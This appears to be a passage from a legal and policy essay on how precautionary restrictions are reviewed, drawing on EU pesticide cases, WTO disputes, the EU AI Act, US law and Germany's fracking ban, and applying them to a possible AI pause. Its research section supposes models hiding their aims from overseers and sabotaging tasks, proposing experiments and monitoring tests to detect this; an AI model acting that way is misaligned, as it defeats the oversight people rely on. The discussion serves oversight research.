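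The matter became more urgent on 30 March 2012, when two studies published in *Science* concluded that ordinary levels of thiamethoxam and imidacloprid could considerably affect the survival of honeybee and bumblebee colonies. In April the Commission asked EFSA to assess the new studies and to update its own risk assessments by the end of the year. EFSA was cautious about the studies because the researchers had used higher concentrations than are normally found in nectar, and in June it called for more research. The Commission kept its deadline, but when EFSA worried about meeting it, the Commission narrowed the task to the use of three substances on seeds and in granules.

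In January 2013 EFSA reported high acute risks to bees from several uses and many gaps in the data, including on the long-term survival of colonies. The member states could not reach a qualified majority for or against restrictions, so the European Commission adopted them itself on 24 May. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 485/2013* banned all amateur use and most uses on around 100 crops, including maize, rapeseed and sunflowers. It still allowed some uses, such as those in greenhouses and on cereals sown in the second half of the year.

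The 2013 regulation also required the manufacturers to submit further data on the risks to bees by the end of 2014. In its preamble, the Commission undertook to begin a review of the new scientific information within two years. It did not commit to finishing the review, and the restrictions would not lapse if it missed that deadline.

The Commission narrowly kept its promise. EFSA opened a call for new data in May 2015, near the end of the two-year period, and published its conclusions on 28 February 2018, when the restrictions had been in force for more than four years.

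The new assessment covered bumblebees and solitary bees as well as honeybees. EFSA considered more than 1,500 studies, 588 of them new, according to Global Agriculture. The results varied with the species, the use and the route of exposure, and some risks were low, but EFSA's *Neonicotinoids* reported that most uses posed a risk to bees. On 29 May 2018 the Commission banned all outdoor use of the three substances and allowed them only in permanent greenhouses.

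The review made the restrictions stricter. A review is meant to find out whether a restriction is right, and here much better evidence supported a broader one, so the change does not mean the provisional stage failed. The approvals then expired between January 2019 and December 2020, after the manufacturers gave up on renewing them. After that, the EU no longer needed a special restriction, because a pesticide without an approval is illegal anyway.

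Enforcement was less consistent, because national governments can grant emergency exemptions from the pesticide rules. In 2021, Greenpeace complained in *EU Court of Justice rejects Bayer attempt to overturn bee-killing pesticide ban* that governments were still granting them. They had also failed to agree on new guidelines for testing pesticides on bees. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that governments could not use emergency exemptions to allow seeds treated with products that the EU had expressly banned for that use.

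### When a review may begin

Bayer, which made two of the substances, and Syngenta, which made the third, sued to overturn the 2013 restrictions. They argued, among other things, that the Commission had no right to open a review in 2012. Article 21 of the EU's pesticide regulation allows the Commission to review an approval "at any time", but the Commission may withdraw or amend the approval only if it concludes that the substance no longer meets the approval criteria.

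On 17 May 2018, the General Court of the European Union ruled against the companies. It held that opening a review requires less evidence than changing an approval, because the review is meant to find out whether the concern is justified. But the court still required new scientific knowledge that raised a concern. Repeated old findings, unfounded suppositions and political considerations would not be enough.

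The judges also had to decide what counts as new knowledge, and they compared current knowledge with what scientists knew at the last full assessment. If each finding were compared only with what was known just before it, a series of small findings, none alarming by itself, could never lead to a review.

Bayer appealed. In *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission*, decided on 6 May 2021, the Court of Justice of the European Union found that the lower court had set too strict a test for opening a review. The Commission may open one on its own initiative "at any time", even without new scientific knowledge. The error did not change the outcome, and the Court dismissed Bayer's appeal.

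To change the approval, however, the Commission must have new data that invalidate the earlier conclusion that the substance met the criteria. It does not have to settle the scientific question. If it provides solid and convincing evidence that raises reasonable doubt, the company has to show that the substance still qualifies. The Court refused to demand stronger evidence against substances already on the market than against new ones.

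Bayer also argued that it should have had the chance to fill the gaps in the data before the Commission acted. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Bayer had a right to comment, which it had used several times, but no right to make the Commission wait for new studies. The lower court had acknowledged that a later deadline would probably have produced a better assessment and might have ruled out some risks that did not exist. But it would have left bees exposed for longer if the risks were real.

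After the appeal, a Bayer spokesperson told the Insurance Journal (2021) that the ruling seemed to give the Commission "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence. Campaigners were delighted, and a policy officer quoted in PAN Europe's *Court of Justice of the EU backs EU decision to restrict neonicotinoids* took the judgment to mean that the Commission may ban a pesticide whenever its toxicity is in doubt.

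Bayer was nearly right about opening a review, but a review alone does not deprive a company of anything. PAN Europe's version omits the requirement that the doubts be reasonable and based on solid evidence.

All of this concerns reviews of a permission. The judges did not have to decide whether Bayer could have enforced the two-year promise to review the restriction, and a promise in a preamble would have been a weak basis for a lawsuit. A late review leaves a restriction in place. It can also leave a permission in place, but through an extension, because EU law lets the Commission extend a pesticide's approval if the renewal procedure runs late for reasons beyond the applicant's control. The Commission did this for boscalid, the substance at issue in the General Court of the European Union's *Pollinis France v European Commission* (2025).

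The neonicotinoid litigation also shows that the 2000 Communication has some legal force. Bayer complained that the Commission had barely examined the economic effects of its restrictions. The General Court assessed this complaint against the Communication and was satisfied by an internal note to the responsible commissioner, which summarised an industry study and the views of campaigners. Precise calculations were unnecessary, because regulators take precautionary measures when they do not know all the consequences. But on the same day, in a case brought by BASF, the court annulled restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not assessed the costs and benefits at all.

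### How consistently the EU follows its guidance

Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, compared the Commission's guidance with what EU institutions did. They searched an EU legal database for the phrase "precautionary principle" and chose 15 cases: four directives, four regulations, three regulatory decisions and four court judgments. They rated each use of the principle from weak to strong, according to how severe the possible harm was, how much evidence the authorities required, and what action they took.

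Of the eight pieces of legislation, three were strong, three moderate and two weak. Two of the strong ones concerned genetically modified organisms. The seven decisions and judgments were more alike. Five were weak, which here means that the authorities or judges demanded firm evidence of harm before accepting a restriction. The main exception was the ban on British beef during the mad cow crisis, which the Court of Justice upheld on much thinner evidence because people might die.

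Garnett and Parsons found that some laws described their restrictions as provisional and required a review when new evidence appeared. But they found no guidance in any of their cases on what would justify re-examining the risk or who had to produce the evidence, even though the Commission had asked in 2000 for that responsibility to be assigned. They also found that authorities rarely weighed costs and benefits as fully as the Commission recommends.

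Syngenta funded the study, which matters because of the company's lawsuit, though the authors state that the views are their own. A larger problem is that the authors chose cases they thought would be informative, so the counts do not show how common each approach is. Some of the inconsistency may also be deliberate. The Commission wants measures to be proportionate, and legislators may reasonably accept less evidence when they fear a disaster than when they are worried about fortified breakfast cereal. However, this does not explain why instructions on review are missing, since legislators could include them as easily in a strict law as in a mild one.

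### Majone's objection

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone attacked the Communication soon after it appeared. In *What Price Safety?* (2002), he argues that the precautionary principle has no sound logical basis, that it invites protectionism, and that the Commission's idea of "provisional" is too loose to constrain anyone.

In the logical argument's example, leaving a chemical alone causes 10 deaths if it is toxic and none if it isn't, while restricting it causes one death either way. A regulator who looks only at the worst case compares 10 deaths with one and always restricts the chemical. A regulator who minimises expected losses restricts it only if the probability that it is toxic, *p*, is above 0.1, because leaving it alone causes 10*p* deaths on average and restricting it causes one.

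Now suppose the toxic chemical would cause only 1.1 deaths instead of 10. The first regulator still restricts it, but the second does so only if *p* is above about 0.91. Majone thinks the precautionary principle pushes regulators to reason like the first one, and so leads them to spend money on remote dangers instead of well-known ones.

Defenders of the principle can answer that the Commission asks regulators for a scientific evaluation, proportionality and an examination of costs and benefits, rather than a look at the worst case alone. EU judges have struck down a measure that lacked an examination of costs and benefits. Majone's own method also needs a value for *p*. He argues that total ignorance amounts to treating all the possibilities as equally likely, but then the value depends on how one lists them. With two possibilities, "harmful" and "harmless", the chance of harm is a half.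 Splitting "harmful" into harm through dust and harm through pollen raises it to two thirds without any new evidence.

Garnett and Parsons report other replies, including that a lack of precaution can also be very costly. They cite a study of 88 alleged false alarms, which concluded that all but four were either real risks or still undecided. The undecided cases might still prove to be false alarms, so this finding is less reassuring than it sounds.

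Majone does accept precaution where the possible loss has no upper limit, since nobody can then calculate an expected value. His example is the threat of serious and irreversible damage. Campaigners for an AI pause would say they fear this kind of loss.

Majone accuses the Commission of a double standard on protectionism. It warns member states not to use precaution as an excuse for blocking each other's goods, but claims wide discretion for the EU in dealing with the rest of the world. He cites the dispute over hormone-treated beef, in which the Commission cancelled further meetings of its own scientific experts in the 1980s after political opposition to their finding that the hormones were safe when properly used.

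The worry that precaution can disguise protectionism is reasonable, and the Commission shares it, at least in its written policy. But the neonicotinoid restrictions are hard to describe as protectionist, since they hurt a German company and a Swiss one. Judges have also provided a check within the EU. In the cases Garnett and Parsons reviewed, judges rejected a Danish ban on fortified fruit juice and a Dutch ban on fortified breakfast cereal for lack of evidence of a real threat to health.

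Majone's objection to the word "provisional" is harder to answer. If a restriction lasts until scientists know enough, and for as long as the authorities consider the risk too high, then the authorities decide one of the two conditions themselves. Majone doubts that a WTO panel could apply such a subjective standard. The Appellate Body has since dealt with part of the problem by insisting that whether the evidence is sufficient is an objective question, whatever level of protection a government has chosen. Whether the risk is still too high remains a political judgement, and under the Communication a government can keep judging it too high for as long as the data are incomplete.

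## Which review duties would bind a restriction on AI

The four conditions of Article 5.7 would not normally apply to an AI pause, because the SPS Agreement covers only measures meant to protect people or animals from additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms in food; people from diseases carried by animals or plants; and animals and plants from pests and diseases. A government that pauses AI because it fears losing control of the technology has none of these purposes.

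The agreement would probably not cover an AI pause motivated by fear of an engineered pandemic either. The WTO Secretariat's introduction, which Weiler and colleagues reprint, places most measures against human disease under a different agreement unless animals or plants carry the disease, as with rabies. A restriction on software for designing crop or livestock diseases is the closest an AI rule could come to being covered.

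A legislature could still copy the Article 5.7 duties into its own statute. If it doesn't, any duty to review has to come from other trade agreements, EU law or the American courts. Those duties are weaker, and many matter only once somebody complains.

### The trade rule on changed circumstances

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, or TBT Agreement, covers mandatory rules about products, from car safety to cigarette labels. Under Article 2.3, a government may not maintain such a rule if the circumstances or objectives behind it no longer exist, or if it could deal with the changed circumstances in a way that restricts trade less.

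Unlike Article 5.7, Article 2.3 lets a government keep a rule for as long as nothing changes. It doesn't require anyone to pay for research, and it sets no timetable.

New knowledge probably counts as a change of circumstances, though this isn't obvious. Suppose a government bans a type of AI model because nobody can tell whether it is dangerous, and five years later researchers show that it never was. The government could argue that nothing has changed, because the model is the same as before. But ignorance about the model was probably one of the circumstances behind the ban. Article 2.2 gives this reading some support, since it lists available scientific and technical information among the things to consider when assessing a risk. A drafter could settle the point by stating in the preamble that the restriction exists because evidence is missing.

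It is unclear whether the TBT Agreement would cover an AI pause. The agreement applies to technical regulations, which set out the characteristics of products or the related methods of production. A ban on selling robots that run on unapproved models would easily fit this definition. A ban on training is harder to fit, because it regulates what a company does on its own computers, and WTO members have never settled whether software delivered online is a product or a service.

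In 2001, the WTO's Appellate Body treated France's ban on products containing asbestos as a technical regulation, but suggested that a bare ban on asbestos fibres might not have been one. A bare ban on AI training looks more like the ban on fibres. But the EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's TBT committee in 2021, so it evidently thought some AI rules could be technical regulations.

### What the palm oil panel said about a late review

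A dispute over biofuel is the best guide to how WTO judges might treat an overdue review. EU countries can count biofuel towards their renewable energy targets. But growing crops for fuel can push food farming into forests and release the carbon stored there, an effect known as indirect land-use change. The EU therefore capped how much biofuel with a high risk of this effect could count towards the targets, and decided to reduce that amount to zero by 2030. Based on its data, the EU classed palm oil as high-risk, but not rapeseed or soybean oil. Malaysia, a major palm oil producer, complained to the WTO.

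In the WTO's *European Union and Certain Member States* (2024), the panel mostly accepted the policy itself. It classified the cap and phase-out as a technical regulation and found that Malaysia had not shown that it restricted trade more than necessary. It also found that the policy related to conservation and was necessary to protect life or health.

The WTO panel ruled against the EU over how it had run the policy. The EU had not reviewed in time the data it used to decide which fuels were high-risk, and its scheme for exempting low-risk fuel had faults. The panel held that these failures resulted in arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail. The EU had therefore breached Article 2.1 of the TBT Agreement, which forbids discrimination. For the same reason, it could not rely on Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT),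 which excuses measures that protect health or natural resources if a government applies them fairly.

This is narrower than a general duty to review, and the panel's conclusions contain no finding under Article 2.3. The late review mattered because the data were used to distinguish between different countries' crops, so old figures could keep a country's crops wrongly in the disfavoured group. An AI pause that treats every developer alike would be harder to challenge on this ground. If a restriction instead favours some countries over others based on a risk ranking, it would be much more open to challenge, and whoever imposes it should schedule updates to the ranking and carry them out.

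Under the exemption scheme, a producer could in principle have its palm oil certified as low-risk. The panel found that the EU's criteria and procedure did not provide what a producer needed to obtain the certificate, and that this was both an unnecessary obstacle to trade and an unreasonable way to administer the rule. A licensing moratorium on AI would be open to a similar complaint if the regulator exempted "demonstrably safe" models without explaining how to demonstrate safety.

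France also lost. It had excluded palm oil from a tax advantage for biofuels, and the panel faulted the exclusion partly because the EU had not reviewed its data. A government that bases its restriction on another body's evidence can therefore be liable if that body does not review the evidence on time.

One panellist dissented and would have found the cap and phase-out fundamentally inconsistent with WTO law. The majority's ruling left the EU free to keep the policy and repair it. WTO members adopted the report in April 2024, and the EU and Malaysia later agreed that the EU would comply by 1 January 2026. This outcome is close to the remedy Lang proposed for a neglected review under Article 5.7.

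Shimizu (2026), in *EU – Palm Oil (DS593&DS600)*, expects the findings on delay to constrain other EU regulations, many of which are prone to late implementing rules and data. That seems right for regulations that depend on periodic updates. The findings would less clearly help a company that objects to an ordinary ban with no data to update.

### Services and licence applications

Much frontier AI reaches foreign customers as an online service, so the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) may matter more than the rules on products. Many of its obligations apply only to sectors that a government has agreed to open. The United States and the EU have both made broad commitments on computer services. GATS counts producing a service as part of supplying it, so a foreign company could argue that a ban on training affects its trade.

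GATS has no equivalent of Article 2.3, but it has rules on licences. Under Article VI, if a supplier needs authorisation in a sector the government has opened, the authority must decide within a reasonable time after receiving a complete application and, on request, tell the applicant how it is progressing. Governments must also provide a tribunal or other procedure for promptly reviewing administrative decisions that affect trade in services. About 70 WTO members have since accepted more detailed rules on handling applications.

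A regulator that accepted applications for AI licences but didn't act on them would breach these rules. It could avoid that breach by promptly refusing every application, but this would in effect be a complete ban. In a 2005 case about American restrictions on internet gambling, the Appellate Body held that a complete ban on supplying a service the government had agreed to admit amounts to a quota of zero, which GATS forbids unless an exception applies.

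The exceptions most likely to apply cover measures necessary to protect public order or human life and health. A government relying on them may not discriminate arbitrarily between countries where like conditions prevail. That wording is very close to the GATT rule on which the EU lost in the palm oil dispute, so a complaint about outdated data could also succeed against a restriction on services.

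None of the rules on applications helps a company under a bare pause, since it has nothing to apply for.

### The security exceptions

A government could also try to avoid these duties by invoking national security. Both GATT and GATS allow a member to take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another emergency in international relations.

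The United States has long argued that only the government concerned can judge whether the exception applies, but WTO panels have disagreed. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), the panel held that it could decide for itself whether there was an emergency and whether the government had acted during it. It left the choice of measures largely to the government, provided they were a plausible response. In 2022 another panel rejected American security arguments for tariffs on steel and aluminium, because a worldwide glut of metal was not serious enough to be an emergency in international relations. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case.

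An AI pause adopted during a military crisis might qualify. A pause adopted to prevent an accident at a domestic laboratory probably would not, however serious the accident could be, because the danger does not come from relations between states.

Neither security exception contains a duty to review. GATS does require members to inform the other members, as fully as possible, when they take or end certain security measures. The TBT Agreement instead lists national security among the legitimate objectives of a technical regulation. As the agreement is worded, Article 2.3 still applies to a technical regulation adopted for security reasons, though a government might argue that the GATT exception excuses it from complying.

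### What the EU's AI Act provides

The EU's AI Act does not give anyone the power to pause training. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Act's restrictions and reviews mostly concern what companies sell or put to use.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus regulation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. The amendments did not change the wording of the five articles most relevant to review, but they did change how some of those articles work.

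**Provisional national measures (Article 79).** A national regulator that has good reason to think an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the regulator orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the regulator must take "all appropriate provisional measures" to keep the system off the national market and notify the European Commission and the other member states.

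"Provisional" here means awaiting confirmation by others. If no other regulator and nobody at the Commission objects within three months, the law treats the measure as justified. If somebody does object, the Commission decides within six months of the notification. A measure the Commission rejects has to go, and one it approves obliges all member states to restrict the system. (The periods shrink to 30 and 60 days for practices that the Act prohibits outright.)

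A measure can therefore stop being provisional after three months without an objection, even if nobody has learned anything more about the system. This makes sense for a rule against breaches of the law, which a company can fix, but less sense for a danger that scientists do not yet understand. Article 82 comes closer to precaution, because it lets a regulator act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The Commission must then evaluate the national measure, but the article sets no deadline for its decision and requires no later review.

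The Omnibus also moved oversight of many frontier systems from national regulators to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Under the European Union's new Article 75, the Office has exclusive authority over systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions including critical infrastructure and products such as medical devices. A national regulator with well-founded suspicions can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

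The same amendments added something close to a review clause. A company under investigation can offer commitments, which the AI Office may make binding. The Office may later reopen the case, on request or on its own initiative, if the facts have materially changed. A company that had promised to withhold a feature could ask to be released from that commitment once new tests showed the feature was harmless, but the Office would not have to agree.

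**Powers over models (Article 93).** Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a company that ignores the request. The Commission can request safety measures only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk at EU level. Under the text, withdrawing the model altogether need only be "necessary and appropriate". It is odd for the harsher step to have the looser test, and a court might well apply the stricter test to both.

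Article 93 sets no time limit or review date. The Commission can also accept binding commitments under this article, but it has no counterpart to the new rule on reopening a case when the facts change. The company has a right to be heard. If the Commission acts too urgently to hear the company first, it must do so afterwards and promptly review the measure. This duty to review is binding, but it applies only once, at the start.

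**Reassessing a designation (Article 52).** The Act imposes extra duties on companies whose models have "systemic risk", such as testing the models for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. A company can request reassessment six months after the Commission designates its model, and again six months after each refusal.

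The request has to contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. This stops companies from repeating the same arguments twice a year and gives them a reason to produce evidence. But the Commission only has to take the request into account, after which it "may" reassess the model. The right to request reassessment covers only models the Commission has designated. A company whose model crossed the compute threshold can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, but the article gives it no right to try again every six months.

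Article 51 separately requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. A pause based on training compute would need a similar duty to stop its threshold from weakening over time.

Under Article 7 of the Act, the Commission may remove a use of AI from the high-risk list if the use no longer poses any significant risk and if removal would not lower the overall level of protection. To add a use, the Commission must find that it poses at least as great a risk as the uses already listed.

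Under these two tests, a listed use could become so much safer than the others that it could not be added today, yet still pose enough risk to stay on the list. There may be good reasons to make removal difficult, but an AI pause drafted this way could outlast the level of danger that justified it.

Removal also depends on the Commission keeping a power that the Parliament and the governments in the Council delegated to it for five years from August 2024. The delegation renews automatically unless one of them objects, and either can revoke it at any time. If either did, the list would remain in force, and only new legislation could shorten it. The Omnibus postponed the rules for listed uses until December 2027.

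Under Article 112 of the EU AI Act, the Commission must assess once a year whether the lists of high-risk systems and prohibited practices need amending, and report its findings to the Parliament and the Council. It must evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The AI Office must develop a method for evaluating risk to guide these reviews.

These binding duties require the Commission to review the rules by set dates and to propose amendments "if necessary". If a report is late, the restriction stays in force. The Parliament, the Council or a member state could sue the Commission for failing to act. A company would find that much harder, because EU law generally lets private parties sue only over a failure to adopt a decision addressed to them.

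An EU pause on training or a licensing moratorium would need new legislation, because the present Act does not require companies to have a licence to release a general-purpose model. The legislature could write whatever review clause it liked. The EU courts have described precaution as a general principle covering public health, safety and the environment, so the case law on pesticides and mad cow disease would probably apply to an AI restriction based on risks to any of these. The EU institutions would then have to amend the restriction if new information changed the perception of the risk, even without a review clause.

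### American law and changed facts

US federal law has no general precautionary duty, and therefore no general duty to review precautionary restrictions. How early a regulator may act depends on the statute. In 1976 a federal appeals court let the Environmental Protection Agency reduce lead in petrol before harm was proven, because the Clean Air Act allowed it to act against a danger. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a stricter workplace limit on benzene because the regulator had not first found a significant risk.

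Courts provide much of the review instead. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, they can set aside arbitrary agency decisions and order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably. Anyone with an interest in a rule can petition the agency to repeal it. An agency must also decide licence applications within a reasonable time.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. Within weeks a federal judge blocked the order, because the department had not explained why one disaster justified stopping every deepwater rig. The department issued a new moratorium and lifted it that October, but was then slow to grant permits. In February 2011 the same judge found the delay on several applications unreasonable. An AI agency could expect similar lawsuits over a pause it imposed on its own authority, and over licences it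 failed to process.

Courts are more reluctant to make an agency reopen an old rule, and they usually accept a refusal if the agency gives a sensible reason. But in *Geller v. FCC* (1979), an appeals court ordered the Federal Communications Commission to reconsider its cable television rules. The agency had adopted them to help bring about a new copyright law, and Congress had since passed one. The court held that an agency can't simply leave a rule in place once the reason for it is gone.

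An agency must also give adequate reasons for lifting a restriction. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the withdrawal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts because the agency had not done so. If an agency had imposed an AI pause by rule, a new administration that disliked the pause could not end it without giving adequate reasons.

The one regular review duty requires agencies to re-examine a rule within ten years if it significantly affects many small businesses. It may not apply to a restriction on frontier AI, which might directly affect only a handful of very large companies. Congress also exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. The Commerce Department used such controls in June 2026 to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw two models.

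If Congress imposed the pause itself, that act would not apply, and a challenger would need a constitutional argument. The most relevant one comes from a dispute over rent control in Washington, which Congress introduced in 1919 during a housing shortage after the First World War. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1921, partly because it was temporary. Congress then extended it, declaring that the emergency continued.

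In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), the owners of an apartment building argued that the emergency justifying rent control had ended. Justice Holmes wrote for the Court that a law resting on an emergency or some other state of facts "may cease to operate if the emergency ceases or the facts change". Judges did not have to accept Congress's declaration of an emergency if it was obviously mistaken. The Court suspected that the emergency had ended by 1924, but because the disputed rent order dated from 1922, it sent the case back to a lower court to establish the conditions in that year.

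*United States v. Carolene Products* (1938) kept the doctrine that a challenger may contest a law by showing that the facts behind it have ceased to exist, but made it much harder to use. The case concerned a 1923 ban on shipping "filled milk" (skimmed milk with added vegetable fat) between states. The Supreme Court upheld the ban because the need for it was at least debatable, and debatable questions were for Congress to decide.

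Such a challenge succeeded against the same ban in 1972, when the law was 49 years old. A federal judge in Illinois held it unconstitutional as applied to a company called Milnot. By then, very similar imitation milk products were moving freely between states, and the judge saw no rational reason left to single out filled milk.

An AI company challenging a restriction would usually face the 1938 test. In 1993 the Supreme Court made that test even easier for the government to pass, holding that an economic law can rest on rational speculation without any evidence. The danger of frontier AI is likely to remain debatable for a long time, so a challenge to the premise of a pause would probably fail. A company might do better if it persuaded judges that training a model is protected speech, which the government needs stronger reasons to restrict.

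The doctrine has more force when a statute depends on a specific, checkable fact. If Congress found that "no method exists to detect hidden sabotage by an AI model", a challenger could try to produce one. A finding that AI "may pose serious risks" would be nearly impossible to disprove. Legislators who want their pause to keep depending on the evidence should therefore write narrow findings, although their lawyers will probably advise broad ones.

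### Binding duties and good practice

The table assumes that a legislature has added no review clause of its own, and that no security exception applies.

| Legal order | Binding on an AI pause | Binding on a licensing moratorium | Good practice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO | If the pause is a technical regulation: end or loosen it when circumstances change. If it treats countries differently: keep the data behind it up to date | The same rules, where they apply. In service sectors the government has opened: decide complete applications within a reasonable time and provide prompt review | The research duty and regular review in Article 5.7 |
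| EU | Amend the restriction if new information changes the perception of the risk | The same, and handle each application within a reasonable time | The regular monitoring and assigned research in the 2000 Communication; a right to request reassessment, as in Article 52 of the AI Act |
| US, restriction by Congress | No duty to review; a court may strike the law down if a challenger shows that its factual basis has gone | The same | Scheduled reviews, funded research and narrow factual findings |
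| US, restriction by an agency | Answer petitions for repeal; reconsider the rule if its basis disappears; give reasons for keeping or lifting it | The same, and decide applications within a reasonable time | Scheduled reviews and funded research, except where the ten-year review for small businesses applies |

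## The duty to do research while the restriction lasts

A legislature that wants research to continue during an AI pause has to require it by statute. The statute has to specify the research question, who must answer it, who pays, and what the researchers must publish, and it has to give them access to models and computing power. It also has to deal with the fact that an AI pause, unlike Japan's fruit restrictions, can forbid the experiments that would show whether it is still needed.

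### Choosing the question

The research has to address the risk behind the restriction, and the exporters' data in the Japanese fruit case did not. AI developers could easily produce data with the same flaw. Suppose a legislature pauses training because nobody can tell whether a more capable model would hide its aims from the people overseeing it. Figures on how often chatbots give wrong answers would not help. Developers would learn more by training a small model to pursue a hidden goal, giving it to a team that does not know the goal, and recording how often the team finds it. Repeating the experiment on larger models would show whether detection gets harder.

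The question "Is advanced AI safe?" is too broad for a statute, since no study could settle it and almost any study could be counted as relevant. If a pause is based on several fears, each needs its own question, because experiments on hidden goals, for example, would reveal little about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

### Germany's unused test wells

Germany wrote a research exception into its ban on shale gas fracking, and nobody used it.

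Fracking means pumping fluid into rock at high pressure to crack it and release gas. Germans had done this in sandstone since the 1960s but had almost no experience with shale. In 2016 Parliament passed a law, effective in 2017, that banned fracking in shale, clay, marl and coal seams but allowed up to four test projects. According to the German government's summary, *No fracking in Germany*, the projects were meant to close gaps in knowledge.

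The central section of the law, set out in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Umwelt, Naturschutz, Bau und Reaktorsicherheit* (2016), looks well designed. The tests had to investigate environmental effects, especially those underground and on water. A commission of six independent experts would evaluate the tests, report every year and invite public comments on its drafts. In 2021 the Bundestag, the German parliament, was to review whether the ban was still appropriate given the science available by then.

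By June 2019 nobody had applied to drill, and Germany's fracking commission decided to follow developments abroad for the next two years, according to *German Fracking Commission Issued First Report* (2019). It also commissioned three studies. The federal environment agency (Umweltbundesamt) summarises the commission's 2021 conclusions in *Fracking zur Schiefergasförderung in Deutschland* (2022). The commission considered the risk to groundwater and surface water low if operators monitored both properly, but found no representative data on methane leaking through the ground.

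In its latest annual report, the commission said it still knew of no application for a test and expected none, so it had no data from any German site to evaluate (Expertenkommission Fracking, 2026).

There are several likely reasons. The law permitted tests but did not require anyone to carry them out, and its section on tests provided no funding. Each test also needed the state government's consent. Lower Saxony, which has the largest deposits, ruled out test drilling, according to ESYS's *Fracking* (2024), a paper from a joint project of the German science academies.

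Companies also had little to gain from testing. Under the government's original bill, which the Deutscher Bundestag considered in 2015, regulators could have permitted commercial fracking in a rock formation once a majority of the commission judged it basically harmless. The final text removed this option, so a company could pay for a successful test and still have no way to produce gas. How much this mattered is unclear, because the Umweltbundesamt expected German shale gas to remain unprofitable anyway.

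The Bundestag then missed its review. In 2021 the economy ministry said that the rules had proven their worth and recommended no changes, Clean Energy Wire reports. During the gas shortage of 2022, the law firm Pinsent Masons pointed out in *German coalition party wants to examine ‘fracking’ option in Germany* that the Bundestag had still not done the review. The commission explained its findings to a parliamentary committee in June 2023, and in June 2026 it still noted that the review was up to the Bundestag. Bayern Innovativ's *Fracking remains a taboo in Germany* (2026) confirms that the ban and the unused exception remain in force.

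The lack of test wells does not excuse the missed review. The commission considers its 2021 report a sufficient basis for the Bundestag to decide, and ESYS notes that the United States alone had drilled around two million wells by 2020. The Umweltbundesamt, which has a seat on the commission, still called the tests necessary in 2022, because each site has its own geology and Germany is more densely populated than the United States. These positions are compatible, because foreign wells can show how dangerous fracking generally is, and that may be enough to decide whether to keep a nationwide ban even though judging a particular site requires drilling there.

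### Who does the research, and with what

The German law assigned the commission to evaluate tests but left others to propose them. An AI statute should instead require a named body to get the experiments done.

Developers have the models and the most experienced staff, but they want results that end the pause. A government that likes its restriction wants results that justify keeping it. An independent institute would be more credible, but it has no frontier models and perhaps not enough computing power to run them. A workable division would have the institute choose the questions and judge the results, while developers provide access and outside teams run the decisive experiments. The government should remain responsible if the work doesn't get done, as it would be under Article 5.7.

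Developers could pay for the research through a levy, since a pause on training would let them keep selling their existing models. The levy should go to the institute, because researchers who depend on a developer for their next grant may hesitate to publish bad news about its models.

Computing power matters as much as money. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses an economic model to compare ways of slowing AI development, including two kinds of pause. In the first, the company uses all its computing power to serve customers, and safety research continues at half its usual speed because the company still learns something from watching its models in use. In the second, the company moves the computing power it had used to make models more capable into safety research, which then runs at 2.16 times its usual speed. Safety research is therefore more than four times as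 fast in the second pause as in the first, though the exact figures depend on assumptions about diminishing returns. A statute that stops training but doesn't cover how the freed computing power is used would probably produce something close to the first kind of pause.

Researchers also need more access to a model than a chat window gives them. To find out whether it is hiding something, they may have to examine its internal workings, retrain copies of it and compare it with versions saved earlier in training. The statute should forbid developers to delete these versions during the pause. Sending copies to dozens of universities would make theft more likely, so outside researchers could work on the developer's machines, while the institute makes sure that the developer doesn't interfere.

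Research teams should publish their plans before they run an experiment, so that neither a developer nor a ministry can quietly drop an unwelcome result. The institute should be able to withhold details that would help attackers, but it could still publish the conclusion and the reason for the secrecy.

### Experiments that the pause would forbid

Much useful research needs no exemption. A pause on training above a compute threshold still allows smaller training runs, and researchers can study existing models without making them more capable. For example, they can test whether monitoring software catches a model sabotaging its task, or whether a method for reading a model's internal state is accurate.

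Other questions concern models that do not exist yet. If the fear is that dangerous behaviour will appear only in more capable models, finding none in today's models will not remove it. Somebody may eventually have to train a stronger model under supervision, in small steps, with tests after each step and an official who can stop the run. This carries some of the risk that the pause is meant to prevent. Keeping the model inside a laboratory reduces that risk but does not remove it, because nobody yet knows the model's properties.

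Any exemption for research can become a loophole. The convention that regulates whaling lets governments issue permits to kill whales for scientific research, and Japan killed about 3,600 minke whales in the Antarctic under one programme that used these permits. In 2014 the International Court of Justice compared the programme's design with its stated aims and ruled that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research.

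The problem would be worse in AI because, as Gan notes, safety research is hard to tell from capability research. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. A study of how dangerous abilities grow with training compute would help a company plan its next model.

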